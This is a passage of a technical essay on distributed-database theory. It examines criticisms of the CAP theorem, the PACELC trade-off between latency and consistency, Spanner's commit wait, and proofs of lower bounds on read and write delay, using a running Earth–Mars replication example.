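A system can be available in the ordinary sense but not in the CAP sense, and vice versa. Suppose Earth holds the central copy, the relay is down 1% of the time, and a tenth of all requests come from Mars. If Earth keeps working alone whenever the relay is down, the agent still handles 99.9% of requests. It is nevertheless unavailable in the CAP sense, while a system that takes a week to answer every request is available. Fox and Brewer's original 1999 definition was closer to ordinary usage, since it required only that a user of the data can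 always reach some replica.

CAP's definition of availability also has a loophole. It requires a response only from sites that have not failed, but it does not prevent an algorithm from making a site fail on purpose. The Mars site could shut itself down after 21 minutes without a reply. It would then not have to respond, Earth would continue with the only copy, and the agent would satisfy the definitions of both consistency and availability during a partition. Kleppmann is clear that nobody intended this, since CAP is supposed to be about whether a cut-off minority can keep operating by itself. But the formal definition allows the deliberate shutdown, so a careful version of the theorem has to exclude it.

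### A partition that ends and one that never does

Kleppmann's most important objection concerns how long a partition lasts. CAP availability requires a response but sets no limit on the wait. If the relay fails at 11:55 and works again from 18:00, the Mars site can hold a read request from 13:00, ask Earth again at 18:00 and return a consistent answer at 18:21, which still satisfies CAP availability.

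The same works for any partition that eventually ends. Kleppmann thinks most real networks have *fair-loss links*, which may lose messages for a while but not forever, so a site that keeps resending eventually gets through. On such links, the majority-based register of Attiya and colleagues is linearizable and always responds eventually. Step 2 of the proof of Theorem 1 fails here because it assumes that a write must finish even if no message ever gets through. With fair-loss links, messages eventually get through, so the site can wait for them. The theorem therefore holds only if partitions can last forever. Gilbert and Lynch allow the network to lose "arbitrarily many" messages, which leaves unclear whether the number can be infinite.

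Allowing endless partitions also creates a problem for eventual consistency, because the replicas never converge if no message from Earth ever reaches Mars. People often cite CAP to show that availability is compatible with eventual consistency but not with linearizability. On Kleppmann's analysis, Theorem 1 does not support this distinction, because both kinds of consistency are possible if every partition ends, and neither is possible in all runs if some partitions never end.

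### The partitionable model

To separate the two, Kleppmann defines a *partitionable model*. Its links may delay messages for any length of time and lose any number of them, even infinitely many, but never invent or duplicate them. Sites never crash, which closes the loophole. Each site has a clock for time-outs, but the clocks are not synchronized.

Two further definitions are needed:

- An algorithm is *terminating* if every operation finishes in finite time in every run the model allows. This is CAP availability under a name that nobody will confuse with uptime.
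- A run is *loss-free* if every message eventually arrives. Links resend lost messages automatically, so a run with a six-hour break can still be loss-free. A run counts as partitioned only if some message never gets through.

Kleppmann then states four results.

**Assertion 1.** Every terminating register has some run in which no messages are lost but the register is not linearizable. The proof is the same as for Corollary 1.1, with the missing messages arriving only after the register returns a stale answer. Clocks therefore do not help if message delay has no limit.

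**Corollary 2.** It follows that no terminating register is linearizable in all loss-free runs.

**Assertion 3** is that no terminating register is eventually consistent in all runs. Kleppmann's definition of eventual consistency here lets a read return the set of all values that have reached the site, and requires that each written value be missing from only finitely many reads. If Earth writes "taken", no message ever arrives, and Mars keeps reading the register forever, then "taken" is missing from infinitely many reads.

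In **Assertion 4**, Kleppmann weakens the requirement to an *opportunistic* guarantee, which has to hold only in loss-free runs. He claims that eventual consistency is achievable in this weaker form, but linearizability with termination is not. Eventual consistency is achievable because each site can answer from its own replica and broadcast every write, and in a loss-free run all the writes arrive.

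The negative half of the assertion, that linearizability is impossible, does not follow as printed. The definition it uses requires neither consistency nor termination in runs where messages are lost forever. A site could therefore forward each request to a central copy and wait for the reply, which would arrive in every loss-free run, making the register linearizable in those runs. We can repair the assertion by requiring a response in all runs but consistency only in loss-free ones. Corollary 2 then rules out linearizability, and the broadcasting algorithm still provides eventual consistency.

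With this repair, the results for a register that must respond to every request are as follows:

| Partitions | Runs in which consistency must hold | Linearizability | Eventual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| always end | all | possible | possible |
| may last forever | all | impossible | impossible |
| may last forever | loss-free runs only | impossible | possible |

Only the last row separates the two kinds of consistency. Kleppmann regards this difference as the key result of CAP, but doubts that it is very interesting, because a real system has to finish its work in a limited time and a promise to respond "eventually" can never be checked. He proposes dropping CAP and asking instead whether the time an operation takes grows with message delay.

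### Brewer's time limit

Brewer had already given a more practical account in 2012, in which a partition is a failure to communicate within a time limit. A program waiting for a message that doesn't come must eventually decide what to do. It can cancel the operation, which reduces availability, or go ahead and risk inconsistency. Retrying only postpones the decision, and retrying forever amounts to choosing consistency.

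This deals with the problem of endless partitions, because a break now counts as a partition once it outlasts the limit. Brooker asks in *CAP and PACELC* how long a network must be down before we call it a partition, and whether a single lost packet counts. On Brewer's view, that depends on how long the operation can wait. A 15-minute break is a partition for a ship that must act in two minutes, but not for a mission planner able to wait a month.

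When a partition is defined by a time limit, it no longer depends on the network alone. One site may detect a partition while another does not, as when Mars's requests time out while Earth reads its own copy normally. Tighter limits also produce more partitions, including some when the network is just slow.

Brewer advised that a site that detects a partition should switch to a special mode in which it restricts risky operations and keeps a log, and that the sites should repair the damage once they reconnect. Similarly, a cash machine that has lost contact with the bank cannot check the balance, but it can still accept deposits and pay out a limited amount, such as $200. If the customer has overdrawn the account, the bank charges a fee and expects repayment. This works because the bank can limit its loss and recover the money later. The agent's fuel reserve is harder to handle, because one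 mission needs all of it and nobody can recover fuel that a ship has burned.

### Mixing the choices

Gilbert and Lynch, also in 2012, defended the theorem by arguing that a system need not make one choice between consistency and availability for everything. An online shop can keep its shopping carts available even if they occasionally lose an update. It can also show slightly outdated stock figures but insist on consistency for payments. Designers can also divide a system by operation, function or user. Brewer mentions that Facebook kept its master copy in one place and let distant users read a closer one. For 20 seconds after a user changed a page, however, Facebook sent that user's reads to the master copy to give the closer copy time to catch up.

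A system can also divide work by geography. A site for classified advertisements could store Californian listings on the west coast and New York listings on the east coast, so that most users find the authoritative copy on a nearby server. In a hierarchy of regions, CAP is less restrictive at the lower levels, where servers are better connected to each other. The Earth–Mars agent could let each planet keep the authoritative record of its own equipment. Only shared items, such as the fuel reserve, would depend on the link between the planets.

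The theorem still applies to each register in a mixed system. If every site must always answer reads and no answer may be stale, a write cannot finish until every replica has it, so if the Mars site becomes unreachable, Earth can no longer complete a write. Gilbert and Lynch also concede that it is often unclear what a mixed system guarantees as a whole, and they leave the question open.

### Objections from practice

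Some critics focus less on CAP's definitions than on which problems engineers should worry about. Stonebraker lists eight kinds of error that can affect a database, including faulty programs, crashes, hardware failures and floods. CAP doesn't help with several of them. If a program writes wrong values into the database, agreement between replicas doesn't correct them. If a bug crashes every replica that runs the same transaction, no choice between consistency and availability will keep the system up. In a later clarification, Stonebraker (2010) objected to relying on CAP alone for engineering guidance because it covers too few kinds of error.

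Disasters are one example of what CAP leaves out. If the Earth site reports a write as done and a fire destroys the site before the update is sent, the write is lost. Earth can prevent this only by waiting for Mars to confirm the write before reporting it as done, which takes about 20 minutes. Stonebraker says few designers accept long delays to guard against rare disasters. The agent would have to weigh speed against the risk of losing data even if its links were perfect.

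The argument that partitions are rare is a weaker criticism of the theorem because it concerns how much CAP matters, not whether it is true. It also depends on the network, and Stonebraker was thinking of networks with many alternative routes.

Brooker (2024), in *Let's Consign CAP to the Cabinet of Curiosities*, makes a similar case for cloud computing. In one example, a partition leaves six of a replicated service's seven clients on the side with a majority of the replicas, where they can still read and write consistent data. The seventh can get stale reads at best. Under CAP's definition, the whole service is unavailable because of that one client, although most engineers would not call it unavailable. Partitions usually separate data centers from each other but not from the internet, so operators can often use a routing system to direct the seventh client to the majority side. Brooker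 concludes that CAP is correct but nearly irrelevant to most people who build cloud systems.

The remedy works only if the client can still reach the healthy side. Brooker grants that CAP matters more for phones, sensors and other devices that lose their connection, which must either accept writes locally and merge them later or refuse updates while disconnected. A mission on Mars faces the same choice when its link to Earth fails, because no routing system can send its requests there. The best argument for ignoring CAP in the cloud therefore does not apply to an agent spread over two planets.

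Burgess, in *Deconstructing the 'CAP theorem' for CM and DevOps*, denies that CAP is a theorem, because its terms are too vague and it has no model of the network or of time. This criticism applies to the CAP slogan but not to the work of Gilbert and Lynch, who state what the network may do and prove a result about it, even if their definitions have gaps. Burgess's argument that availability needs a time limit is stronger. Whoever sends a request must decide how long to wait, because without a limit they cannot tell an unavailable service from a slow one.

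Burgess also argues that all consistency is "eventual", since signals travel at finite speed and distant observers can never share one up-to-date view. Two replicas 10 light-minutes apart cannot both change at the moment of a write, but linearizability does not require this. It allows a write to take as long as necessary, so finite signal speed makes consistency slow but still possible.

Still, a consistent answer can be out of date when it arrives. Suppose Mars sends a read request at 12:00, Earth replies "free" at 12:11, and a client on Earth writes "taken" at 12:15. The reply reaches Mars at 12:21. The answer is linearizable because the write happened during the read, but the fuel was taken six minutes earlier. This is another reason to claim the fuel with a single "take it if it is free" operation.

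The dispute has continued. Jaffray (2024), in *CAP is Good, Actually*, thinks both the reverence for CAP in introductory texts and the many attacks on it miss the point. Kleppmann and Riccomini (2026), in the widely used textbook *Designing Data-Intensive Applications, 2nd Edition*, open their chapter on consistency with two "competing philosophies" for handling replicas, one of which is eventual consistency. In The BugBash podcast's *Re-Designing Data-Intensive Applications* (2026), they discuss whether to replace CAP with "offline availability". Kleppmann's critique illustrates what this could mean with a phone calendar, which should let its owner check and add appointments in a tunnel and sync the changes later.

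### The theorem with a deadline

None of these objections refutes the theorem. If partitions can last forever and working sites may not crash to avoid answering requests, no register can be both linearizable and available in every run. But the result is narrow, because it concerns a single value and its definition of availability sets no time limit on responses.

The CAP theorem is more useful if every request must get a response within a time D. Earth receives a write at time 0 and must confirm it by D. A client on Mars then sends a read request, which the Mars site must answer by 2D. If no message gets through between the planets during this time, the Mars site can't know about the write and returns the old value. A partition of length 2D is therefore enough for the proof, which otherwise needs an endless one. If the agent allows 30 minutes for each response, an hour without contact can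 force it to miss a deadline or give a stale answer.

For a ship with two minutes to act, D is 2 minutes and the critical break lasts only 4 minutes. A message from Earth takes 10 minutes to arrive even when everything works, so the Mars site can face the same choice without a break.

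## PACELC: the trade between delay and consistency when nothing has failed

Even when the link to Earth works, the Mars site must either answer from its own replica, which may be stale, or wait about 20 minutes for a reply from Earth. CAP does not cover this choice because it sets no limit on the wait. Daniel Abadi, then a database researcher at Yale, wrote in a 2010 blog post and a 2012 article that the choice between delay and consistency had arguably influenced several well-known databases more than CAP had.

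Those databases supplied data for web pages that a server assembles while the user waits. Abadi cited evidence that an extra 100 milliseconds can sharply reduce the chance that a customer stays or returns. Keeping distant replicas consistent can add several times that delay.

### Why replicas cost time

Abadi's argument has three premises:

1. A highly available system needs replicas. If it runs for long enough, some component will fail, and the data on it become unreachable unless another site already has a copy.
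2. There are only three ways to update replicas. The system can send each update to all of them at once, to one agreed site first, or to an arbitrary site first.
3. Each of these ways costs either delay or consistency.

Replicas have to exist before anything fails, so the possibility of failure is enough to create the trade-off between delay and consistency. CAP's trade-off, between consistency and availability, arises only during a partition. A system that must survive the loss of a whole data center also needs its replicas far apart, which slows the messages between them.

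We have to check the third premise case by case. Suppose first that updates go to all replicas at once, and that the fuel record names the mission that has the fuel. At 12:00 a client on Earth writes "mission A" and a client on Mars writes "mission B". If each site applies updates as they arrive, Earth ends up with "mission B" and Mars with "mission A". To prevent this, the sites must apply updates in the same order. One site can number all the updates, but then every other site must send its updates there first. Alternatively, the sites can run an agreement protocol, but even the fastest one Abadi mentions needs a full round trip.

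In the second case, one agreed site, the *master*, receives every update first and so determines the order. If the master waits for all replicas to confirm, the slowest one determines the delay. If it doesn't wait, reads from the master are consistent but slow for distant clients, who also have no alternative when the master is overloaded. Reads from the nearest replica are fast but may be stale. Numbering the updates can ensure that a client never sees them out of order, but this guarantee is weaker than linearizability.

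In the third case, any site may accept an update first. If it waits for the others, it has the same delays as a master that waits, and it may need extra time to resolve simultaneous updates. If it does not wait, reads can be stale and writes can conflict.

For the Earth–Mars agent, with Earth as the master and no time spent on processing, the options are:

| Where updates go first | Delay | Consistency |
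|---|---|---|
| Both sites, no common order | none | replicas can end up different |
| Both sites, common order | at least 20 minutes for some writes | can be linearizable |
| Earth, which waits for Mars | at least 20 minutes for every write | linearizable if reads wait for unfinished writes |
| Earth, which does not wait; all reads go to Earth | 20 minutes for every request on Mars | linearizable |
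| Earth, which does not wait; reads are local | 20 minutes for a write on Mars | stale reads on Mars |
| Either site, which waits for the other | at least 20 minutes for every write | linearizable if the sites also order conflicting writes and reads wait |
| Either site, which does not wait | none | stale reads, conflicting writes |

Only the two options that give up consistency on both planets avoid delay altogether. There may be methods not listed here, but formal results confirm the trade-off and give minimum waiting times.

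### Waiting for some of the replicas

A system can also wait for some replicas and update the rest later. Let N be the number of replicas, W the number that must confirm a write before it counts as finished, and R the number that a read consults. If

R + W > N,

every group of R replicas shares at least R + W − N members with every group of W. A read therefore always reaches a replica that has the latest finished write. Engineers call such groups *quorums*.

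Suppose the agent adds a station 6 light-minutes from each planet, so that N = 3. The Mars site's own replica responds immediately, the station's takes 12 minutes and Earth's takes 20.

| W | R | R + W | Write on Mars | Read on Mars | Does every read reach the latest finished write? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | no wait | no wait | no |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 12 minutes | no wait | no |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | yes |
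| 3 | 1 | 4 | 20 minutes | no wait | yes |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | no wait | 20 minutes | yes |

The last three rows meet the condition, and each includes a wait. The agent can choose whether the wait occurs on reads or writes. If it reads the record often and rarely changes it, W = 3 and R = 1 would save the most time, but one unreachable site would then block all writes.

Overlap alone does not make the record linearizable. One read might return the new value from an unfinished write at the station, and a later read from Earth and Mars might return the old value. Attiya and colleagues' register prevents this by adding a step to each read, which can take another 12 minutes on Mars.

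### The four classes

PACELC, pronounced "pass-elk", combines the two trade-offs. If there is a partition (P), the system keeps either availability (A) or consistency (C). Else (E), when the network works normally, it keeps either low latency (L) or consistency (C). A system labelled PA/EL keeps availability during a partition and low latency otherwise.

Abadi's examples from 2012 describe default settings at that time and are not a guide to current products:

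| Class | During a partition | Otherwise | Examples in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA/EL | gives up consistency | gives up consistency | Dynamo, Cassandra, Riak |
| PC/EC | gives up availability | accepts delay | VoltDB, Megastore, BigTable |
| PA/EC | gives up consistency | accepts delay | MongoDB |
| PC/EL | gives up availability | gives up consistency | PNUTS |

The first two classes are the easiest to understand. Amazon built Dynamo for services such as its shopping cart. A system like Dynamo needs code to merge conflicting updates after a partition, and the same code can also let it respond faster when nothing has failed. VoltDB's designers chose to keep consistency in both situations.

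MongoDB normally sent reads and writes through a master. If a partition cut the master off, the other sites elected a new one and continued. The old master saved its unreplicated writes in a separate directory, and people had to merge them by hand. Abadi conceded that MongoDB was not available in the CAP sense, since the minority side stopped working, but classed it as PA because partitions harmed its consistency more than its availability.

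Abadi's best evidence that latency had driven design was PNUTS, Yahoo's store for user data. Each item had a master, which sent updates to distant replicas without waiting for them. Users could read from any replica, so reads could be stale even when nothing had failed. If a partition made the master unreachable, PNUTS rejected updates to the item. Its designers had given up both consistency and availability, although CAP requires giving up only one. Faster responses explain this design better than availability does, because designers who weakened consistency to keep updates available during partitions would have let the other replicas accept them.

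This argument is convincing for PNUTS but does not show that CAP was unimportant elsewhere. Abadi accepted that the designers of Dynamo, Cassandra and Riak probably had partitions in mind. In PNUTS, stale reads also let users who were cut off from a master still read its data. According to Bailis and Kingsbury's *The Network is Reliable*, Yahoo's developers later found the original rule too strict when networks or servers failed, and added weaker options that kept data available.

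Abadi explained that the "PC" in PC/EL means only that the system does not lower its usual level of consistency during a partition. The label is easy to misread as describing a system that becomes consistent when its network breaks. Suppose the Earth–Mars agent works like PNUTS, with Earth as the master. Normally the Mars replica is about 10 minutes behind. After a six-hour break it is more than six hours behind, but the consistency guarantee is unchanged, because the updates it has received are still in the right order and Mars has accepted no conflicting writes.

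### What consistent reads cost in practice

Abadi cited an experiment with Cassandra in which reads that checked several replicas could take four or more times as long as reads from any one replica. The servers were all in one cluster, so the difference came mainly from extra work, not distance. In the same experiment, Cassandra's quorum reads took 1.5 to 3 times as long as a rival system's consistent reads, which went to a single leader. The delay that consistency adds therefore also depends on how a system provides it.

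Hiroshi Wada and colleagues seemed to contradict Abadi when they found that consistent reads from SimpleDB, an Amazon database, took hardly any longer than ordinary ones. However, they tested it within a single Amazon region and suspected that SimpleDB sent all consistent reads to a master, which adds little delay when the master is nearby and not overloaded. Abadi expected a clear difference if the master had been in another region. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, also warns in its documentation that consistent reads may be slower and that the system may handle fewer of them.

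Neither experiment measured the cost of distance, which matters most for a large agent and which no software can remove.

### How rare are partitions?

Abadi considered partitions "somewhat rare", and inferred that a trade-off present all the time could matter more. Published failure data give a mixed picture.

The most detailed figures come from CENIC, a network with more than 200 routers across California. Bailis and Kingsbury report that researchers found over 500 partitions in five years, or about one every four days. Half of those caused by software lasted less than 2.7 minutes, and half of those caused by hardware lasted less than 32 minutes. But the longest 5% of the hardware partitions lasted at least 3.7 days.

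Networks also fail at companies with large data centers. *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google recorded 40 partitions in two years from failures of the switches that connect racks of servers. Chubby, a Google service that other programs use for coordination, had nine outages longer than 30 seconds in 700 days. Bailis and Kingsbury attribute six of them to network maintenance or suspected connection problems.

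*A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (Meza, Xu and colleagues) reports that Facebook had never seen a catastrophic partition that separated its data centers from each other. Individual links between the data centers typically failed every few weeks or months and took hours to repair. The network had spare routes, so a cut cable that might otherwise have caused a partition usually reduced capacity and sometimes increased latency.

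These figures are hard to compare because a partition may cut off one server or half a continent. Bailis and Kingsbury call their survey informal and warn that companies rarely publish details. They also mention engineers at financial firms with expensive networks that almost never partition.

Abadi's main point holds even if partitions happen regularly. A site that loses contact for one hour every week is partitioned 0.6% of the time, and it still has to choose between delay and consistency during the other 99.4%.

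Designers still can't ignore partitions, because even a short one can do lasting damage. Alquraan and colleagues examined 136 partition-related failures in 25 systems and classed 104 as catastrophic, for example because the system lost data or crashed. In 21% of the failures, the system remained in a faulty state after the network recovered. The study deliberately excluded minor problems, so we can infer little from these figures about how a typical partition ends.

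### Spanner, a database that accepts the delay

Google's Spanner is a database that stores data across several data centers or continents. It keeps the data consistent even though this adds delay, which makes it PC/EC in Abadi's terms. *Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2012) describes how the database uses clocks to order transactions.

Each group of replicas has a leader, which gives each write a timestamp. A write also needs confirmation from a majority of the group. If one transaction finishes before another starts, the second must get the later timestamp, even if a leader on another continent issues it. Ordinary clocks can't guarantee this because they may disagree slightly.

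Spanner therefore uses a service called TrueTime, which relies on GPS receivers and atomic clocks. TrueTime returns an interval that is certain to contain the true time. In 2012 the uncertainty was usually between 1 and 7 milliseconds in each direction. A leader follows two rules:

1. When the request to commit a transaction arrives, choose a timestamp s no earlier than the latest time the clock considers possible.
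2. Do not let anyone see the result until s has definitely passed. Corbett and colleagues call this *commit wait*.

Suppose the uncertainty is 4 milliseconds and the interval at arrival is 0 to 8 milliseconds past noon. The leader sets the timestamp to 8, then waits until the earliest possible time is later than 8, which takes about 8 milliseconds.

If transaction 1 commits before transaction 2 starts, the rules give

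s₁ < commit of 1 < start of 2 ≤ arrival of 2's commit request ≤ s₂.

The first step follows from commit wait, the second is the assumption, and the third holds because a transaction cannot ask to commit before it starts. The last step follows from rule 1. The two leaders do not need to exchange a message to get the order right.

In a test with data centers less than a millisecond apart, commit wait added about 5 milliseconds to a write. Google's advertising system, F1, had five replicas on the two coasts of the United States. Its reads averaged 8.7 milliseconds, single-site commits 72.3, and multi-site commits 103.0. Waiting out clock uncertainty was thus a small part of the delay. Lock conflicts between transactions and the distance between the coasts also contributed.

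The timestamps also let a nearby replica serve a consistent past state. A replica can answer a query about time t once it has confirmed that it has every write up to t. Suppose the Earth–Mars agent uses this scheme, with Earth as the only leader, constantly streaming updates to Mars. At 12:15 the Mars site can return the record exactly as it stood at 12:05. For a current read at 12:00, it must wait until 12:10, when everything Earth wrote up to 12:00 has arrived. The read is linearizable and takes 10 minutes instead of 20, because Mars does not have to send a request first. Better clocks cannot remove the remaining 10 minutes, which is the time Earth's writes take to reach Mars.

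Brewer, by then a vice president at Google, argued in 2017 that Spanner was "effectively CA". It is technically CP, because it gives up availability if a partition prevents a majority from forming. But Google's internal version was available more than 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, and its users wrote their programs as if it never failed. Network problems caused 7.6% of incidents, and none had led to a large outage. Brewer attributed this mainly to Google's private network rather than to TrueTime. Each data center on that network typically has at least three independent fiber connections.

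This is an insider's account, and Brewer admitted to a bias in Spanner's favor. If it is right, a company that controls its whole network can make partitions rare enough for most users to ignore, but its users still have to wait for messages because, as Brewer noted, the speed of light limits even Google's network.

### Objections to PACELC

One objection to PACELC is that it counts one trade-off twice, because delay and unavailability are the same thing. Abadi largely agreed, since an unavailable system is just one with an extremely long delay. He initially counted a web service as unavailable once its delay exceeded a typical time-out of a few seconds, but then dropped the distinction and treated both as delay. Kleppmann goes further and proposes dropping CAP altogether.

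The distinction is still useful for planning. The agent knows that an exchange with Earth takes 20 minutes, so it can ask early enough. It may not know when a broken relay will work again. But a ship with two minutes to act can't get an answer from Earth in time in either case.

Another objection is that the trade-off disappears if all requests go to one nearby copy. Abadi accepted this in a 2017 essay, *Hazelcast and the Mythical PA/EC System* (posted by Petrik, 2018). Hazelcast stores programs' data in the memory of a cluster of machines, and its users mostly run their programs in the same place as the cluster. They need replicas in case a machine fails, not to bring data closer. All requests can therefore go to the main copy, so answers are both fast and consistent. Abadi concluded that the second half of PACELC assumes that requests may come from anywhere.

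For an agent on two planets, this assumption usually holds for any record that both sites need, so the trade-off remains.

Abadi also found Hazelcast to be a better example of a PA/EC system than MongoDB. If its main copy fails, another takes over, even though it may lack some recent writes. Abadi had doubted that many designers would want this combination, because a program that can already handle inconsistent data after a failure could also accept it in normal operation and save time. But repairing inconsistencies can be expensive, for example when a company has to refund a customer, so a company may put availability first and still want as few inconsistencies as possible.

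Critics also find the labels too coarse. Brooker calls PC/EL "madness" because a label that needs a warning against its obvious reading has the same kind of flaw as CAP. PACELC also does not define when a partition begins, and TU Delft's course page *Beyond Consistency* notes that PA/EC systems inherit this ambiguity from CAP. Both sources prefer a longer name, PACELCA, whose final A is a reminder that a system without a partition is also available. The extra letter makes the labels easier to read but does not define what counts as a partition.

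A single label can also hide differences between settings, so it fits a particular configuration better than a whole product. Users of Dynamo-style databases could raise R and W to get more consistency but slower responses. Hazelcast becomes PA/EL if users let each program keep a local cache, and it also favors low latency by default when it copies data between distant clusters. Brooker still considers PACELC more useful than CAP for beginners, because it shows that consistency can add delay even when the network works. But two systems with the same label can have very different delays. Spanner's commits took about a tenth of a second across the United States, while an equally consistent write between Earth and Mars could take 20 minutes.

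## How much waiting consistency requires

The 20-minute write between Earth and Mars belongs to one kind of protocol, and a cleverer protocol could be faster. No protocol can avoid the wait altogether. If r is the longest time a read takes, w the longest time a write takes and d the message delay, then every linearizable register satisfies

r + w ≥ d.

If a signal takes 10 minutes to travel between the planets, the agent can have fast reads or fast writes, but the times for a read and a write must add up to at least 10 minutes. This result is older than CAP.

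### The first proof, with two flags

The bound comes from research on computers whose processors share memory. Sandberg and Lipton's *PRAM* (1988) proposed a shared memory that can reach an inconsistent state and is simpler, faster and cheaper in return. Attiya and Welch's *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability* credits Sandberg and Lipton with the bound and states its timing assumptions precisely.

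Both pairs proved it for *sequential consistency*, which is weaker than linearizability, so the limit applies to linearizability too. Under sequential consistency, all operations must appear to happen one at a time, in a single order that keeps each site's own requests in sequence. That order need not match real time between sites, so a read on Mars may return an old value after a write on Earth has finished.

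The proof uses two registers, which we can picture as flags, one for each planet. Both start down. At 12:00 each site raises its own flag and then looks at the other's. Suppose these two steps take less than 10 minutes in total. Both sites then finish before any message can arrive, so each sees the other's flag down. But in any single order that keeps each site's steps in sequence, the site that looks last does so after both flags are up, so it should see a raised flag. The memory is therefore not sequentially consistent.

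The agent could use such flags to protect its fuel by letting a site commit the reserve only if it reads the other site's flag as down. If the flags are sequentially consistent, at least one site reads a raised flag, so the two never both commit. Both may hold back, though, which wastes the fuel. If the operations are faster than the bound allows, both sites can commit.

This argument does not depend on real time between sites. *Arbitration-Free Consistency is Available (and Vice Versa)* (2025) proves CAP without relying on it either.

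### Golab's theorem

Golab (2018), in *Proving PACELC*, extended the bound to the asynchronous model, in which Gilbert and Lynch had proved CAP. The older version does not fit this model because a process may pause for any length of time before it sends a message, so reads and writes have no maximum duration. Golab therefore uses the times r and w that one read and one write take in a particular run, and lets d be a lower limit on message delay. An outside observer measures these times with a clock that the processes cannot access.

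Theorem 3.1 concerns a register that starts at v₀ and is consistent in every run. If every request in a run gets a response, and one process's write of a different value v₁ overlaps in time with another process's read, then r + w ≥ d.

The read must return either v₁ or v₀, which gives two cases.

1. **The read returns v₁.** Some chain of messages must then lead from the start of the write to the end of the read. Without one, we could shift the events in time so that the read ends before the write begins, and neither process would notice. The read would return v₁ before anyone had written it, which contradicts consistency. The chain contains at least one message, so at least d passes between the start of the write and the end of the read. Since the two operations overlap, their combined length covers this whole period, and r + w ≥ d.

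2. **The read returns v₀.** Now a chain must lead from the start of the read to the end of the write. Without one, we could shift the events so that the write ends before the read begins. The read would then return v₀ although v₁ was already in place, and would be stale. At least d therefore passes between the start of the read and the end of the write, and again r + w ≥ d.

The overlap matters because a read that begins hours after a write may find the new value waiting in its own replica.

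Golab's proof assumes only *regularity*, which is weaker than linearizability. Regularity lets a read that overlaps a write return either the old or the new value, even if an earlier read has already returned the new one. A system therefore has to wait just to avoid plain stale reads, even if it doesn't follow the stricter rules of linearizability.

The read or the write must therefore take at least d/2, which is 5 minutes for the Earth–Mars agent. Even if no message is lost and computing takes no time, a system cannot guarantee both consistency and operations faster than half the minimum message delay. Golab presents this result as the formal version of the second half of PACELC.

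### CAP as a consequence

Golab then derives the CAP theorem from the bound. Suppose a register is consistent and available in every run, including runs where the network loses messages.

1. Let the network lose everything. One process writes v₁, and as soon as the write has finished, another process reads. Both operations finish because the register is available, and the read returns v₁ because the register is consistent.
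2. Stop the run just after the read. Up to this point, nobody can tell whether the messages are lost or late.
3. Continue the run by delivering all the messages. Nothing is lost any more, and both operations are over.
4. Move the request for the read to just before the response to the write. The two events happen at different sites and no message connects them, so neither process notices. The operations now overlap, and Theorem 3.1 applies.

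Because the messages in this run arrive only after the read has finished, we can choose their delay to be longer than r + w. That contradicts the theorem, so no such register exists.

Gilbert and Lynch proved the CAP theorem by asking what a site can know when no message reaches it. Golab's proof explains the same result in terms of delay. A consistent operation must take longer as message delay grows, so if messages are delayed forever, the operation never finishes.

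### Reaching the bound

Attiya and Welch also showed that the bound cannot be improved when the network loses no messages and every message takes exactly a known time d. Two algorithms that keep a copy of the register at each site meet it exactly.

- *Instant reads*: a site that receives a write sends the new value to all the others, waits for d, then changes its own copy and reports "done". The others change their copies when the message arrives. A read returns the local copy at once.
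- *Instant writes*: a site that receives a write sends the new value and reports "done" at once, but changes its own copy only after d. A read waits for d and then returns the local copy.

Either way, all copies change at the same moment. If Earth receives a write of "taken" at 12:00, the copies on both planets change at 12:10. If reads are instant, nobody can see "taken" before 12:10 or "free" afterwards, just as with a single copy. If writes are instant, a read that begins on Mars at 12:01 returns at 12:11, so it includes the write that finished at 12:00.

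The agent can also divide the wait between writes and reads. Suppose a write reports "done" after 7 minutes and a read waits 3 minutes before checking the local copy. A read that begins at 12:07, when Earth reports "done", checks the copy at 12:10 and returns "taken". Attiya and Welch mention that Mavronicolas and Roth later found algorithms for every such division under sequential consistency.

Synchronized clocks can make a variable delay act like a constant one. Each message carries the time it was sent, and the receiver holds any message that arrives early until d has passed since that time. The agent therefore needs good clocks and a reliable maximum for the delay.

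Neither algorithm checks that a message has arrived. If the relay fails, Earth still reports "done" at 12:10, and Mars keeps answering "free". Practical systems such as Dynamo therefore wait for acknowledgements. Golab points out that this takes at least twice the bound, which is why the agent's acknowledged writes take 20 minutes. With majority quorums, reads and writes each take at least 2d.

### Claiming the fuel takes a full crossing

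An agent can choose which operation on a register has to wait, but it has no such choice when claiming the fuel. The claim is like removing the only token from a shared queue, where the site that removes the token gets the fuel. Attiya and Welch proved that removing an item from a queue takes at least d in the worst case, even with perfect clocks and constant delays, although adding an item can be instant.

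The proof is short if the token is in the queue from the start. Suppose that removal always takes less than d. If Earth alone tries to remove the token at noon, it succeeds, and so does Mars if it tries alone. If both try at noon, neither can receive a message from the other before it finishes, so each behaves as if it were alone, and the queue gives out its only token twice.

One algorithm achieves this time. A site announces its claim with a timestamp, waits for d, and then handles all the claims it knows of in timestamp order. Suppose Earth claims the fuel at 12:00 and Mars claims it at 12:04. Any claim Mars made by 12:00 would reach Earth by 12:10. None does, so Earth takes the fuel. Mars hears of Earth's earlier claim at 12:10 and gives way. With good clocks and reliable links, a claim therefore takes 10 minutes instead of the 20 needed for a question and a reply, and no algorithm can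 guarantee a shorter time. Attiya and Welch say that their results extend easily to operations such as test-and-set, the standard form of "take it if it is free".

### Uncertain delays

Attiya and Welch also studied the case where messages take between d − u and d, where u is the *uncertainty* of the delay. If clocks run at the correct rate but may show different times, neither reads nor writes can be instant in a linearizable register. In the worst case, a write takes at least u/2 if there are two writers and a separate reader, and a read takes at least u/4 if there are two readers and a separate writer. Kleppmann credits Mavronicolas and Roth with raising the lower bound for reads to u/2.

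Suppose messages between Earth, Mars and a third site take 10 to 14 minutes, so u is 4 minutes. The instant-read algorithm fails here. Earth receives a write of "taken" at 12:00, and the update reaches Mars at 12:10 but the third site only at 12:14. A client on Mars reads "taken" at 12:11, and a client at the third site then reads "free" at 12:12. A single copy would never go back to its old value. If the clocks agreed, Mars could hold the update until 12:14, but it can't time this reliably if its clock may be wrong.

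The proof for writes exploits the same weakness. Suppose a write always took less than 2 minutes.

| | Original run | Shifted run |
|---|---|---|
| Earth begins to write 1 | 12:00 | 12:02 |
| Mars begins to write 2 | 12:02 | 12:00 |
| Third site reads | 12:04, gets 2 | 12:04, gets 2 |
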